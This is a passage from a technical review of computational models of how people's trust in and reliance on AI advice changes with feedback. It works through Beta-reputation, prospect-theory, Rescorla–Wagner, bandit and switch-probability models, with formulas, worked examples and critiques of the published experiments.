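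|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| 10 (8 right) | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| 100 (80 right) | 0.615 | 0.618 | 0.604 |

The first failure would lower this user's trust by 0.20, but a failure after 100 cases lowers it by only about 0.01, even though the user gives each failure the same weight of 50.

To find where trust ends up, suppose the AI has been right in a share r of n cases. Then α has grown by n·r·wₛ and β by n·(1 − r)·w_f. For large n these amounts swamp the starting values, and trust approaches

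r·wₛ / [r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f]

At 80 per cent accuracy, trust settles at 16 / (16 + 10) = 0.615, well below the true rate. For trust to settle at 0.80, the AI would have to be right about 91 per cent of the time. If the two weights are equal, they cancel, and trust settles at r, the AI's true accuracy.

Equal weights of 1 produce the estimate that Bayes' rule gives for an unknown, constant success rate with a Beta prior. A user who started at Beta(1, 1), which treats every possible accuracy as equally likely, and then saw 15 correct recommendations out of 20 would estimate the accuracy as 16/22, or 0.73. Unequal weights measure how far a user departs from this rational benchmark.

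The size of the weights matters less than their ratio. Dividing all four numbers in the example by 20 gives Beta(3, 2) with weights of 1 and 2.5, and doesn't change the predicted trust after any case. This user starts with as much evidence as five successes would provide and gives each failure two and a half times the weight of a success. The larger numbers only make the distribution narrower, so under the model, the user's ratings should stay closer to the predicted trust.

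### Do failures really count for more?

Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three patterns from earlier experiments. Present trust depends on trust a moment before (continuity), failures affect trust more than successes do (negativity bias), and trust settles with repeated use (stabilization). These names come from *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

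Negativity bias is harder to establish than it looks, because trust can fall further after a failure than it rises after a success even when both outcomes have equal weight. If each has a weight of 20 and trust starts at Beta(60, 40), a success raises trust by 0.067, but a failure lowers it by 0.10, to 60/120. With equal weights, this happens whenever trust is above one half, because a failure is then more surprising than a success. Most automation that people use works more than half the time, so we should expect unbiased users to show a larger drop after failures too.

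A success can also move trust more than a failure does, even when the user gives failures more weight. With wₛ = 20, w_f = 50 and D = 100, this happens if trust is below one third. To detect a bias, researchers therefore have to compare the weights and not just the sizes of the changes in trust. Guo and Yang estimated the weights and found that w_f was generally larger than wₛ.

Even that doesn't prove that people underestimate the machine. Participants rated the drones' reliability and their trust in them separately after every trial, and the model fits the trust ratings. On Lee and See's definition, trust also concerns what a person stands to lose. Someone could correctly believe that an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and still rate their trust at 0.6 because its mistakes are serious. The gap between 0.615 and 0.80 is an error only if the user means the rating as an estimate of accuracy.

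### How well the Beta model predicts trust ratings

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant steered four drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. The two tasks had separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time. The drones raised an alert when they detected a threat, and these alerts were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Participants completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each one.

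The researchers treated each participant in turn as a new user and the other 38 as earlier users. They used the earlier users' ratings to find which parameter values were common, then chose the new user's four parameters to make that person's ratings as probable as possible while favouring the common values. In the main test, the model received the new user's first 10 ratings and then one rating every 10 trials, and predicted the rest.

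The average RMSE was 0.072. More frequent ratings helped, though not dramatically:

| Ratings after the first 10 trials | Average error |
|---|---|
| Every 2 trials | 0.059 |
| Every 5 trials | 0.064 |
| Every 10 trials | 0.072 |
| Every 25 trials | 0.085 |

The length of the initial period mattered even less. With later ratings every 10 trials, the error was 0.076 after 5 initial ratings and 0.068 after 40. A few early ratings and the other users' data are evidently enough to estimate most people's trust.

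On the same data, Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101 and OPTIMo had an error of 0.139. But Guo and Yang gave both models only the robot's performance history, so OPTIMo lacked the takeover data it normally learns from. In Xu's test, which included takeovers, OPTIMo predicted better than individual fits of Lee and Moray's model. The results show that the Beta model predicts trust better than the other two from a performance record alone, but they don't show which model would predict best if behaviour were also available.

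The comparison leaves out a simpler rule, which predicts that trust will stay at its last reported value. This rule might do quite well, since most participants' trust settled after a while. Without it, we can't tell how much of the model's accuracy comes from tracking the drones' performance and how much comes from receiving the user's reported trust every 10 trials.

Guo and Yang also found three types of user. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" followed the drones' performance and settled, the trust of "oscillators" kept fluctuating, and "disbelievers" reported low trust however the drones performed. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. The researchers sorted people by their average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and the model's prediction error for them. The Bayesian group is therefore defined partly by how well the model predicts its members, so its existence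 is not separate evidence that they think in a Bayesian way.

Oscillators, whose trust keeps swinging widely, are a particular problem for the model because its distribution of trust narrows with every trial. In the example with weights of 20 and 50, the standard deviation falls from 0.049 at the start to 0.009 after 100 cases. By then the model allows for almost no variation in a user's ratings.

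All these results concern reported trust. To predict reliance, such as whether a user with trust of 0.615 will follow the next recommendation, the model would need an additional rule that turns trust into decisions.

### When the AI changes, or feedback is less simple

In the Beta model, a failure on the first trial counts as much as one on the hundredth, which makes sense only if the AI's accuracy stays constant, as Guo and Yang assume. If the AI in the example got everything wrong after the first 100 cases, it would take 29 failures to bring trust down from 0.615 to 0.40, a drop that a single failure could cause at the start. Someone whose trust changed this way would be slow to notice a faulty software update. A model with a few discrete trust levels could easily represent a user who noticed it sooner.

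The model also assumes that each result is either a success or a failure and that the user learns it at once. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) relaxes the first assumption by updating trust at every step of a task with a continuous reward, so partial success can count. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* addresses the second. In that study, 53 people did a visual search task with AI recommendations over several weeks, and the researchers predicted their reported trust from ten variables, mostly about different kinds of delayed feedback. A decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no splits, worked best of the six types of model compared. The tree can accommodate more kinds of feedback than the Beta model, but it provides no rational benchmark.

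### Hu and colleagues' rule

A running estimate can respond to a changing AI if it gives recent results more weight. Hu, Akash and colleagues developed a model of this kind in *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* (2019), first published online in 2018. It followed a linear model of trust in an obstacle-detecting sensor, which several of the same researchers had presented as Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017) in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*. In the newer model, trust depends on recent experience, accumulated trust and an expectation bias. Li and colleagues, who adapted it as a baseline for their own hidden Markov model, write the change in trust as

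zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + αₑ(βₑeₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁) + αₐ(Aₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁) + αₒ(βₒo − zₜ₋₁)

Here z is trust, now a continuous quantity, and each bracket is the distance between present trust and something that pulls on it:

- βₑeₜ₋₁ is the level of trust that the latest feedback suggests.
- Aₜ₋₁ is accumulated trust, an average of past trust that gives more weight to recent values.
- βₒo is the level that the user's background leads them to expect.

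The three α's set how strongly each one pulls. After each case, accumulated trust also moves part of the way towards the latest trust level:

Aₜ = γzₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)Aₜ₋₁

Because accumulated trust changes more slowly than trust itself, it draws trust back towards its usual level after an isolated failure.

A simplified example shows how this differs from the Beta model. Leave out accumulated trust, and suppose that a success pulls trust towards 1 and a failure towards 0, with αₑ = 0.2. Suppose also that the user's background pulls trust towards 0.5, with αₒ = 0.1. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, trust hovers around

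(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.70

From there, a success adds 0.04 and a failure subtracts 0.16, whether the user has seen ten cases or a thousand. Three failures in a row bring trust down to 0.35. The user therefore notices quickly when the AI gets worse, but their trust never fully settles. A forgetful running estimate loses part of the Beta model's explanation for stable trust, which made that model attractive.

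The bias term also has a lasting effect. If the user's background pulled trust towards 0.2 instead, trust would hover around 0.60, and no amount of experience would close the gap. In the Beta model, by contrast, two users with the same weights but different starting points eventually agree. With the earlier weights and an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, users starting at Beta(60, 40) and Beta(20, 80) would begin 0.40 apart and be less than 0.04 apart after 40 cases.

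Some evidence favours a lasting effect of disposition. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants' general propensity to trust still predicted their trust after 40 trials with an automated system, as did the system's reliability. The Beta model could account for this if more trusting people also gave successes more weight. But in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, where pharmacists rated their trust in an AI after each of 100 trials, propensity did not significantly predict how much trust changed from one trial to the next. If both findings held for the same task, they would suggest that disposition affects a person's level of trust more than it affects their reaction to each result, as a standing bias would.

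Hu and colleagues estimated their model from two experiments. The first, with 581 people, was designed to make participants' trust rise and fall several times. The second, with 333 people, separated two kinds of failure: misses, when the machine fails to report something that is there, and false alarms. The Beta model gives both the same weight. They found that national culture and gender significantly affected trust. Participants from the United States trusted the machine less than participants from India did, and reacted more strongly to misses. Such differences could affect whether a designer makes a detector lean towards misses or false alarms.

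### An estimate that depends on the difficulty of the case

A single running estimate also leaves out how hard each case is, which users can see. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time may be nearly perfect on easy cases and little better than guessing on hard ones. In *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the user estimates a hidden property of the AI, the amount of noise in its perception. This estimate and the apparent difficulty of the present case give the chance that the AI is right, which Ding and colleagues equate with trust.

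In one experiment, 21 people watched five balls move towards a point and judged which would arrive first. The difficulty depended on how far apart the arrivals were. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation and decided whether to accept its answer or keep their own. They completed three blocks of 100 trials, with AIs that were right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. They rated their confidence in the 60 per cent AI significantly lower than in the 90 per cent AI, but their ratings of the 80 and 90 per cent AIs didn't differ significantly. People may need more than 100 trials to notice a moderate difference in accuracy, or the sample may have been too small to detect a difference in their ratings.

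The model then predicts reliance by comparing expected rewards. Participants gained or lost 30 points when they relied on the AI and 10 when they relied on themselves. If p is the chance that the AI is right and q the chance that the participant is, relying on the AI is worth 30(2p − 1) points on average and relying on oneself is worth 10(2q − 1). A participant who was 90 per cent sure of their own answer should have deferred to an AI with a 64 per cent chance of being right. The same level of trust could lead to very different behaviour under other payoffs.

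Ding and colleagues report that the model predicted 97.6 per cent of decisions correctly. This figure overstates the model's accuracy, because they chose each participant's cut-off between relying and not relying to maximise accuracy on those same decisions. It would be fairer to set the cut-off using some of a person's decisions and test the model on the others.

### Learning to correct the AI's stated confidence

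Many AI systems report their confidence in each recommendation, so users can learn how that confidence relates to accuracy as well as how accurate the system is overall. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI that overstates or understates its confidence. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour was more common and its confidence in that judgement. They decided whether the AI was right and received immediate feedback. The colours were actually equally common, so participants could rely only on what they had learned about the AI's confidence.

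The AI was right half the time on average, so a user who tracked only its overall accuracy would have done no better than chance. The four groups differed in what the AI's confidence figure meant. With a standard AI, users did best to believe it when it was more than 50 per cent confident. The cut-off was 75 per cent with an overconfident AI and 25 per cent with an underconfident one. In the fourth group, the AI was probably right when its confidence was low.

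Li and Steyvers model the user's perceived accuracy v, given the AI's stated confidence c, as

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

The expression log[c / (1 − c)] is the log-odds of c, which is zero when c is 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below it. The intercept b, which the researchers call baseline trust, raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every level of confidence. The slope w is the user's sensitivity to confidence, and a negative w means the user treats high confidence as a bad sign.

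After each trial the user compares the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with what they expected. The difference, δ = g − v, then changes both quantities:

- b increases by α_b × δ
- w increases by α_w × δ × log[c / (1 − c)]

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to explain conditioning in animals. The learning rates α_b and α_w each have one value for trials where the AI is right and another for trials where it is wrong. With the starting values of b and w, that makes six parameters per person.

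On average, participants started with baseline trust b = 0.60 and sensitivity w = 0.69. A user with these values expects an AI reporting 90 per cent confidence to be right 89 per cent of the time. If the AI is wrong, δ = −0.89. With the average learning rates for errors in the overconfident group, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, b drops to 0.19 but w only to 0.59. The next time the AI reports 90 per cent confidence, the user expects it to be right 82 per cent of the time.

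All four groups improved from the first ten trials to the last ten:

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the overconfident group, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and in the underconfident group it rose from 0.57 to 2.5. Sensitivity reached 2.7 to 2.9 in every group except the reversed one. These averages imply that by the end, people believed the overconfident AI when its stated confidence was above about 66 per cent, and the underconfident one when it was above about 29 per cent. They had made most, but not quite all, of the necessary correction.

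Failures may not always affect trust more than successes do. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust had a higher learning rate for errors (0.46) than for correct answers (0.29), but with the underconfident AI the rate was higher for correct answers (0.51) than for errors (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from whichever outcome best reveals how the AI's confidence is miscalibrated. If so, the heavier weight on failures in the drone experiment may not be a fixed feature of human trust, and a weight estimated with one AI may not apply to another.

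Many participants in the reversed-confidence group did not learn the reversal. Forty-four per cent were right on no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups. Those who did learn ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, which means that they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. The others ended at 0.01, so they had stopped treating it as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one. The two subgroups adjusted baseline trust at similar rates, but after an error by the AI, the learning rate for sensitivity was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for the rest.

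A model with a single trust variable would miss this difference, because both subgroups changed their general opinion of the AI at about the same speed. However, "baseline trust" here means how often the user expects an AI with 50 per cent confidence to be right. Participants had no answer of their own and couldn't choose whether to rely on the AI, so the experiment shows how people learn about an advisor but not how much they will rely on it.

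*How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports evidence that mental load affects some of the ways people update their trust during AI-assisted decisions more than others. In Li and Steyvers' terms, a busy user might still lower their baseline trust after a string of errors but fail to learn which confidence figures to discount, and so get no better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad.

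## Reliance explained without a trust state

If the AI's record and the payoffs together determine whether someone follows its advice, a model doesn't need a separate trust variable. A hidden trust state can also be misleading. In the armour task, for example, choices that saved time could look like changes in trust. A model based on the payoffs can predict such choices directly. It also needs few parameters, and an observer can calculate everything it stores about the AI from outcomes already recorded.

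### The cost-benefit model

*Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* (Wang, Lu and Yin, 2022) models reliance without a trust state. In the model, the user estimates the value of accepting and of rejecting the advice, then chooses between them with some randomness. In the experiment, people judged whether loan applicants would default. The AI stated its confidence in each recommendation, and participants received no feedback during the task. Li and colleagues later adapted the model to rounds with feedback. Their four-step version replaces the stated confidence with an estimate based on the AI's record.

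**Estimate the AI's accuracy.** With cᵢ equal to 1 if the AI was right on case i and 0 if it was wrong, perceived accuracy before case t is

ĉₜ = Σᵢ εᵗ⁻¹⁻ⁱ cᵢ / Σᵢ εᵗ⁻¹⁻ⁱ

where both sums run over the earlier cases, i = 1 to t − 1. The discount factor ε lies between 0 and 1. At 1, every case counts equally, and lower values give more weight to recent ones. Suppose the AI has been right three times and wrong once. With ε = 0.8, perceived accuracy is 0.66 if the error came last and 0.83 if it came first. With ε = 1 it is 0.75 either way.

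**Distort the probability.** The weighting function

w(p) = pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

comes from cumulative prospect theory, an economic account of how people choose under risk. If k is 1, nothing changes. If k is below 1, probabilities move towards one half, and if it is above 1, they move away from it.

**Compare the payoffs.** Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong answer cost λ. Then

U(accept) = (1 + λ) w(ĉ) − λ

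U(reject) = 1 − (1 + λ) w(ĉ)

There are only two possible answers, so a user who rejects the advice is right exactly when the AI is wrong.

**Choose.** The probability of accepting is

P(accept) = exp[δU(accept)] / (exp[δU(accept)] + exp[δU(reject)])

where δ is the user's sensitivity to payoffs. At δ = 0 the user chooses at random, and at high values the user almost always takes the better option.

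Li and colleagues used penalties of half the reward and twice the reward. With perceived accuracy of 0.75, no distortion and δ = 1, the model gives:

| | Penalty half the reward (λ = 0.5) | Penalty twice the reward (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of accepting | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Utility of rejecting | −0.125 | −1.25 |
| Advantage of accepting | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Chance of accepting | 0.68 | 0.82 |

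The higher penalty lowers the value of accepting, but it lowers the value of the alternative even more, so users become more likely to accept. The advantage of accepting is (1 + λ)(2w − 1), which is positive for any penalty when w is above one half. In this model, changing the penalty can therefore make users more consistent, but it can't make accepting the worse option.

### Stakes and the user's own judgement

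The penalty seems to affect more than the payoffs. Wang and colleagues fitted their model separately to each penalty group, and estimated k at 1.99 for the 190 people with the low penalty and 0.63 for the 214 with the high one. These values would turn a probability of 0.75 into 0.90 under the low penalty and 0.67 under the high one. If δ stayed at 1, the chance of accepting would then be 0.77 with the low penalty and 0.73 with the high one, which reverses the order in the table.

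The fitted distortion changed with the stakes, which weakens the case for fitting the model at one level of stakes and using it at another. That possibility was one of the model's main attractions, since its formulas include the penalty. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) uses a k of 0.63 to simulate how people respond to an AI's advice. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this value may suit only decisions where mistakes carry a high penalty.

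Wang and colleagues also found that people take their own view of the case into account. Models that used only the AI's output predicted decisions worse than a plain logistic regression did. The best version combined the AI's confidence with the user's own probability that the recommendation was right:

log-odds(combined) = γ × [log-odds(AI) + log-odds(user)]

With γ = 1, two estimates of 60 per cent combine to 69 per cent, as they should if they are independent evidence. Lower values of γ discount both estimates. The user's own view also affected the choice directly, making acceptance more likely when the user confidently agreed with the AI and less likely when they confidently disagreed. With both adjustments, the model predicted as well as the logistic regression on average.

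The researchers predicted these participants' own answers from those of 211 other people who had judged loans without the AI, rather than asking the participants directly, so the model describes an average user. Li and colleagues' adaptation leaves out the user's own judgement. It gives a plausible recommendation and an absurd one the same chance of acceptance if the AI's record is the same, so it is a weaker alternative to a trust model than it could have been.

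Other experiments support the general idea. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who believed the AI was more accurate gave its recommendations more weight, and people who were more confident in their own prior judgement gave them less weight. The effects were modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight rose by 0.034 for every 10-percentage-point increase in believed accuracy.

### What has to be carried forward

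The discounted record also carries information from one case to the next. It falls after an error and recovers after later successes, so a graph of it could easily be mistaken for a graph of trust. A hidden-state model differs because it has to carry something beyond the observed record between cases.

Suppose two users see the AI get the first case right, but one had accepted its advice and the other had rejected it. In the worked example with two trust levels, the user who accepted has a 0.77 chance of accepting the next recommendation, compared with 0.63 for the user who rejected, because each decision is evidence of the user's trust. The cost-benefit model gives both users the same chance, since both have seen the AI be right once.

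A modeller can narrow this gap by letting ε, k and δ differ between users. Earlier decisions then help to predict later ones, because they are evidence of that user's parameter values. But the model still can't represent a user who follows advice readily at first and later becomes wary for reasons that aren't in the record.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea. In one version of their model, users repeat their last action with probability π, regardless of that action's value. The researchers suggest this repetition could reflect inherent trust or distrust, but they estimated π at 0. This is also evidence against lasting differences in trust between people, because if some participants had generally trusted the AI and others had not, each person would have tended to repeat their decisions. However, participants never learned whether the AI was right, so the result provides little evidence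 about trust that changes with feedback.

People can adjust quickly when they get feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports initial evidence that participants matched their reliance on a language model to its accuracy over a small number of interactions. A record of past outcomes that gives older ones less weight could explain this.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides evidence that the record isn't enough. Its 240 participants did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. The AI was right 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time on these tasks. On each trial, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and rated the AI's chance of being right next time.

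People whose final rating on one task was 10 points higher began the next task with a rating about 3 points higher. Once the researchers included this final rating, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task did not improve the prediction. People who had seen the same success rate therefore carried different expectations forward. Two other explanations remain possible. A success rate ignores the order of the outcomes, so a record that gave older outcomes less weight might have predicted more. Some people may also tend to give high ratings, and the estimate rose to about 4 points in an analysis that didn't allow for stable differences between participants.

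Even so, people carried forward an expectation about accuracy, and they used it much as a cost-benefit model would suggest. A rating 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21 per cent, while 10 more points of confidence in their own ability lowered them by about 14 per cent. The discounted record is less able to explain where expectations start, because it has no value before the first case. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation raised people's expectation at the start of a task by 8.4 percentage points.

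*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same researchers, reanalysed these data and found that 67 per cent of ratings did not change after feedback. A discounted record would change after almost every surprising outcome. Participants who never changed a rating had seen feedback that was, on average, just as surprising as what the others saw, so a single updating rule for everyone can't be right. But an unchanged rating doesn't prove an unchanged belief, since people may round their answers or ignore small changes.

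Ten trials are also too few to show which rule a person follows. The researchers simulated users with known rules and tried to identify each user's rule from ten trials. They succeeded 60 per cent of the time for users who never updated, but only 4 per cent of the time for users who discounted older evidence.

### Predicting reliance directly

A model can also predict the user's decision directly from what an observer knows, without using payoffs. Li and colleagues compared three such models with their hidden Markov model. Each used the person's background, the current case, the penalty for a mistake and the last feedback to predict acceptance or rejection. The simplest was a logistic regression, and the other two were more flexible. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They can capture combinations, such as an error that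 matters only when the stakes are high. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent neural network that processes the cases in order and updates a set of internal numbers at each one.

The regression and the trees use only the last round of feedback, so an error two rounds ago does not affect their predictions. They retain less history than the cost-benefit model, while the LSTM can retain much more. Since the feedback includes the user's own decision, the LSTM receives the same history of decisions and outcomes from which a hidden Markov model infers trust. With enough data, it could learn to track something like trust without anyone having defined it. In that sense the LSTM has a hidden state, but its internal numbers have no agreed meaning. Li and colleagues' 4,900 decisions were not much data for training such a network.

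Simple methods can do well here. Wang and colleagues tried several direct models on their loan data, including boosted trees, and logistic regression predicted best.

The main drawback of predicting reliance directly is that the user's decisions are harder to explain. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) observes that black-box models adapt easily to different kinds of AI assistance but make it hard to work out the mental process behind a decision. A direct model might predict that a user will reject the next recommendation after an error, but it wouldn't show whether the user now expects more errors or has only started to check the advice more carefully. A designer might want to show the AI's full record to a user who expects more errors and leave alone one who is only checking more carefully.

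### Learning when advice deserves to be followed

The models described so far predict what the user will do. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) instead try to learn when someone should follow advice. They say they are not trying to uncover people's trust.

A bandit problem takes its name from slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to learn by trying them. In a contextual bandit, the player also sees information that bears on which machine will pay best this time. Here the "machines" are the possible answers to a case, and the procedure is:

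1. The algorithm receives the details of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and their provisional joint decision.
2. It estimates which answer will earn the highest reward.
3. It marks an opinion as trustworthy if it matches that answer and as untrustworthy if it doesn't.
4. Once the outcome is known, it uses the reward to improve its estimates.

One of the three algorithms they tested, LinUCB, scores each answer o in context x as

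score(o) = θₒᵀx + √(xᵀAₒ⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted reward, a weighted sum of the inputs. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₒ summarises the contexts in which the algorithm has already chosen o, so the bonus is larger in contexts unlike those. This makes the algorithm more likely to try answers it has little data on. The other two algorithms use a decision tree and a neural network.

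Henrique and Santos replayed data from three earlier experiments. In these, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, estimated the risk that released defendants would break their release terms, and diagnosed growths in the bowel from colonoscopy videos. As a share of the highest possible reward, the main results were:

| Data | Person with AI | AI alone | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
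|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating (high-agreement group) | 64% | 70% | 94% (LinUCB) | 40% (tree) |
| Release risk (advice shown after a first estimate) | 58% | 60% | 68% (tree) | 50% (network) |
| Colonoscopy | 69% | 73% | 91% (network) | 51% (tree) |

The best algorithm beat both the AI and the person with AI help every time, but it was a different algorithm each time, and the worst one always did worse than the people had done. A designer would therefore need earlier data from the same task to choose between them. The colonoscopy result may overstate how well the method works, because the data contain 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 growths. Each growth came up about 17 times on average, so the algorithm may partly have learned to recognise particular growths. Like Li and colleagues' model, the method assumes immediate and accurate feedback.

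This approach doesn't model the user. Nobody in the three experiments saw the algorithm's verdicts, so the results don't show whether people would have followed them. When a question has only two possible answers, marking an opinion as untrustworthy amounts to recommending the other answer, so the algorithm becomes a second advisor. A person who ignores good advice from the first advisor might also ignore the algorithm, and predicting that would again require a model of the person.

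*Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2021) uses a bandit to model how a person decides on each trial whether to rely on their own judgement or ask the AI for advice, given the trial's difficulty. Because a bandit learns from the rewards each option has produced, this model is closer to the discounted record than to a hidden trust state.

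## What agreement and accuracy feedback reveal

Researchers fit models with and without a trust variable to much the same data: what the AI recommended, what the user decided, and whether the AI was right. If users see the advice before they answer, these data don't show what they would have decided alone. Outside the laboratory, users may never learn whether the AI was right, and most of these models then lack the input that makes trust change.

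### Why agreement is ambiguous

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. A user who would be right 70 per cent of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would agree with the AI in 62 per cent of cases even if it had no influence on them. Both would be right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent. If the user defers to the AI in about 32 per cent of the cases where they would otherwise disagree, the agreement rate rises to 74 per cent.

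A user who is right 90 per cent of the time and ignores the AI completely would also agree with it in 74 per cent of cases, because both are right in 72 per cent and both are wrong in 2 per cent. Watching either user for a thousand more cases would give a more precise estimate of the agreement rate, but it wouldn't show which explanation was correct.

The same ambiguity affects changes in agreement over time. Feedback helps users learn about the task as well as the AI. If a user who never defers improves from 70 to 90 per cent accuracy, their agreement with the AI rises from 62 to 74 per cent. A model that treats each acceptance as evidence of trust, as the armour model does with compliance, could wrongly estimate that trust has grown.

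Knowing the correct answers helps, because the user who defers accepts far more wrong advice than the skilled user does. But it doesn't settle the matter if the user and the AI tend to find the same cases hard. Consider a third user, who also never defers. This user is right in 80 per cent of the cases that the AI gets right, but in only half of those that it gets wrong:

| User | Agreement rate | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice |
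|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, defers in 32% of disagreements | 74% | 79% | 52% |
| 90% accurate, never defers | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| Shares some of the AI's errors, never defers | 74% | 80% | 50% |

The first and third users are almost indistinguishable, although one adopts the advisor's answer in a third of disagreements and the other never does. The same cases are often hard for both the person and the advisor. For example, a blurred scan is hard for both a radiologist and a program to read.

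### Asking for a first answer

The most direct remedy is to ask users for an answer before they see the advice. The switch rate is then 32 per cent for the first user and zero for the other two.

This takes extra time on every case, and committing to an answer may make people think harder. It also leaves less data, because only disagreements count. In 20 cases, the first user would disagree with the AI about eight times and switch two or three times, which is too few to show whether their trust was changing. Switching can also be a sign of doubt in their own answer rather than trust in the AI, since someone who was guessing has little reason to defend their first answer.

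### Estimating the answer the user never gave

The alternative is to estimate what the user would have answered alone. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, do this by having people complete some cases without the AI.

1. From the unaided answers, estimate each person's ability a, and each case's difficulty d and discrimination s, which is how sharply the case separates more able people from less able ones.
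2. Calculate the probability θ that a given person would have answered a given case correctly alone, using log[θ / (1 − θ)] = s·a − d.
3. Find the switch probability α that best explains the answers people gave with the AI's help.

Here α is the chance that a person adopts the AI's answer when their own would have been different. If the AI is right, the probability that the final answer matches its recommendation is

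θ + (1 − θ)α

If the AI is wrong, the probability is

w + (1 − w)α, where w = (1 − θ) / (L − 1)

L is the number of possible answers, and w is the chance that the person would have made the same mistake alone. The formula for w assumes that people's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, bear and truck. Each participant received advice from one of three versions of an image classifier and did not know its accuracy. One version was less accurate than people on average, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. The classifier highlighted the most likely categories, using darker shades for higher confidence, and participants learned the correct answer after every image.

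Sixty people saw the AI's advice together with each image. They classified 256 images, alternating between blocks of 48 with the AI and 16 without it. Another 75 people classified 192 images, giving their own answer to each before seeing the advice. Tejeda and colleagues could then compare the switch probabilities they inferred for the first group with the switch rates they observed in the second.

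The patterns were similar, though the numbers did not match exactly. In both groups, people were more likely to take the AI's answer when they had little confidence in their own, when the AI was confident, and when they had the more accurate classifier. Accuracy with the AI's help was also similar:

| Classifier | Saw advice with the image | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 57% | 56% |
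| About as accurate | 62% | 61% |
| More accurate | 68% | 65% |

Asking for a first answer doesn't seem to have changed the results much in this task. People also used the advice well. The average participant's inferred pattern of switching did better than 97, 87 and 92 per cent of randomly generated patterns for the three classifiers.

Because the model estimates the difficulty of each image, it can allow for images that most people get wrong. But the experiment was an easier test than a yes-or-no question would be, because it had 16 categories. A person who would be right 70 per cent of the time has a 30 per cent chance of making the AI's mistake when there are two answers, but only a 2 per cent chance when there are 16. Someone who gives the AI's wrong answer in the experiment has almost certainly copied it, unless the mistake is a natural one. If both the person and the classifier would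 mistake a blurred cat for a dog, the model will tend to count their agreement as deference.

The model also treats each person's pattern of switching as fixed. Tejeda and colleagues leave the question of how it develops over time to later work, so α measures reliance but not how feedback changes it. One could combine the two approaches by letting a hidden trust state determine α. A match would then not count as evidence of trust when the user would probably have given the same answer anyway.

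### Learning about an advisor without feedback

People who never find out who was right can still compare the advice with their own opinion. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) tested whether people use this comparison to decide whom to trust. Participants saw photographs of women and heard recorded human voices. A program decided what each advisor said, but the advisors were not presented as AI systems.

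Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. They gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, heard an advisor's opinion, and then gave a final answer and confidence rating. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant's first answers were about 70 per cent correct. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others received no feedback on individual answers. The researchers measured trust through ratings and influence, meaning how far the advice moved a participant's confidence.

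Pescetelli and Yeung compared three rules for estimating an advisor's reliability. The accuracy rule uses feedback to count how often the advisor was right. The agreement rule counts the advisor as right whenever the advice matches the user's first answer. The third rule also uses agreement, but gives it more weight when the user was confident.

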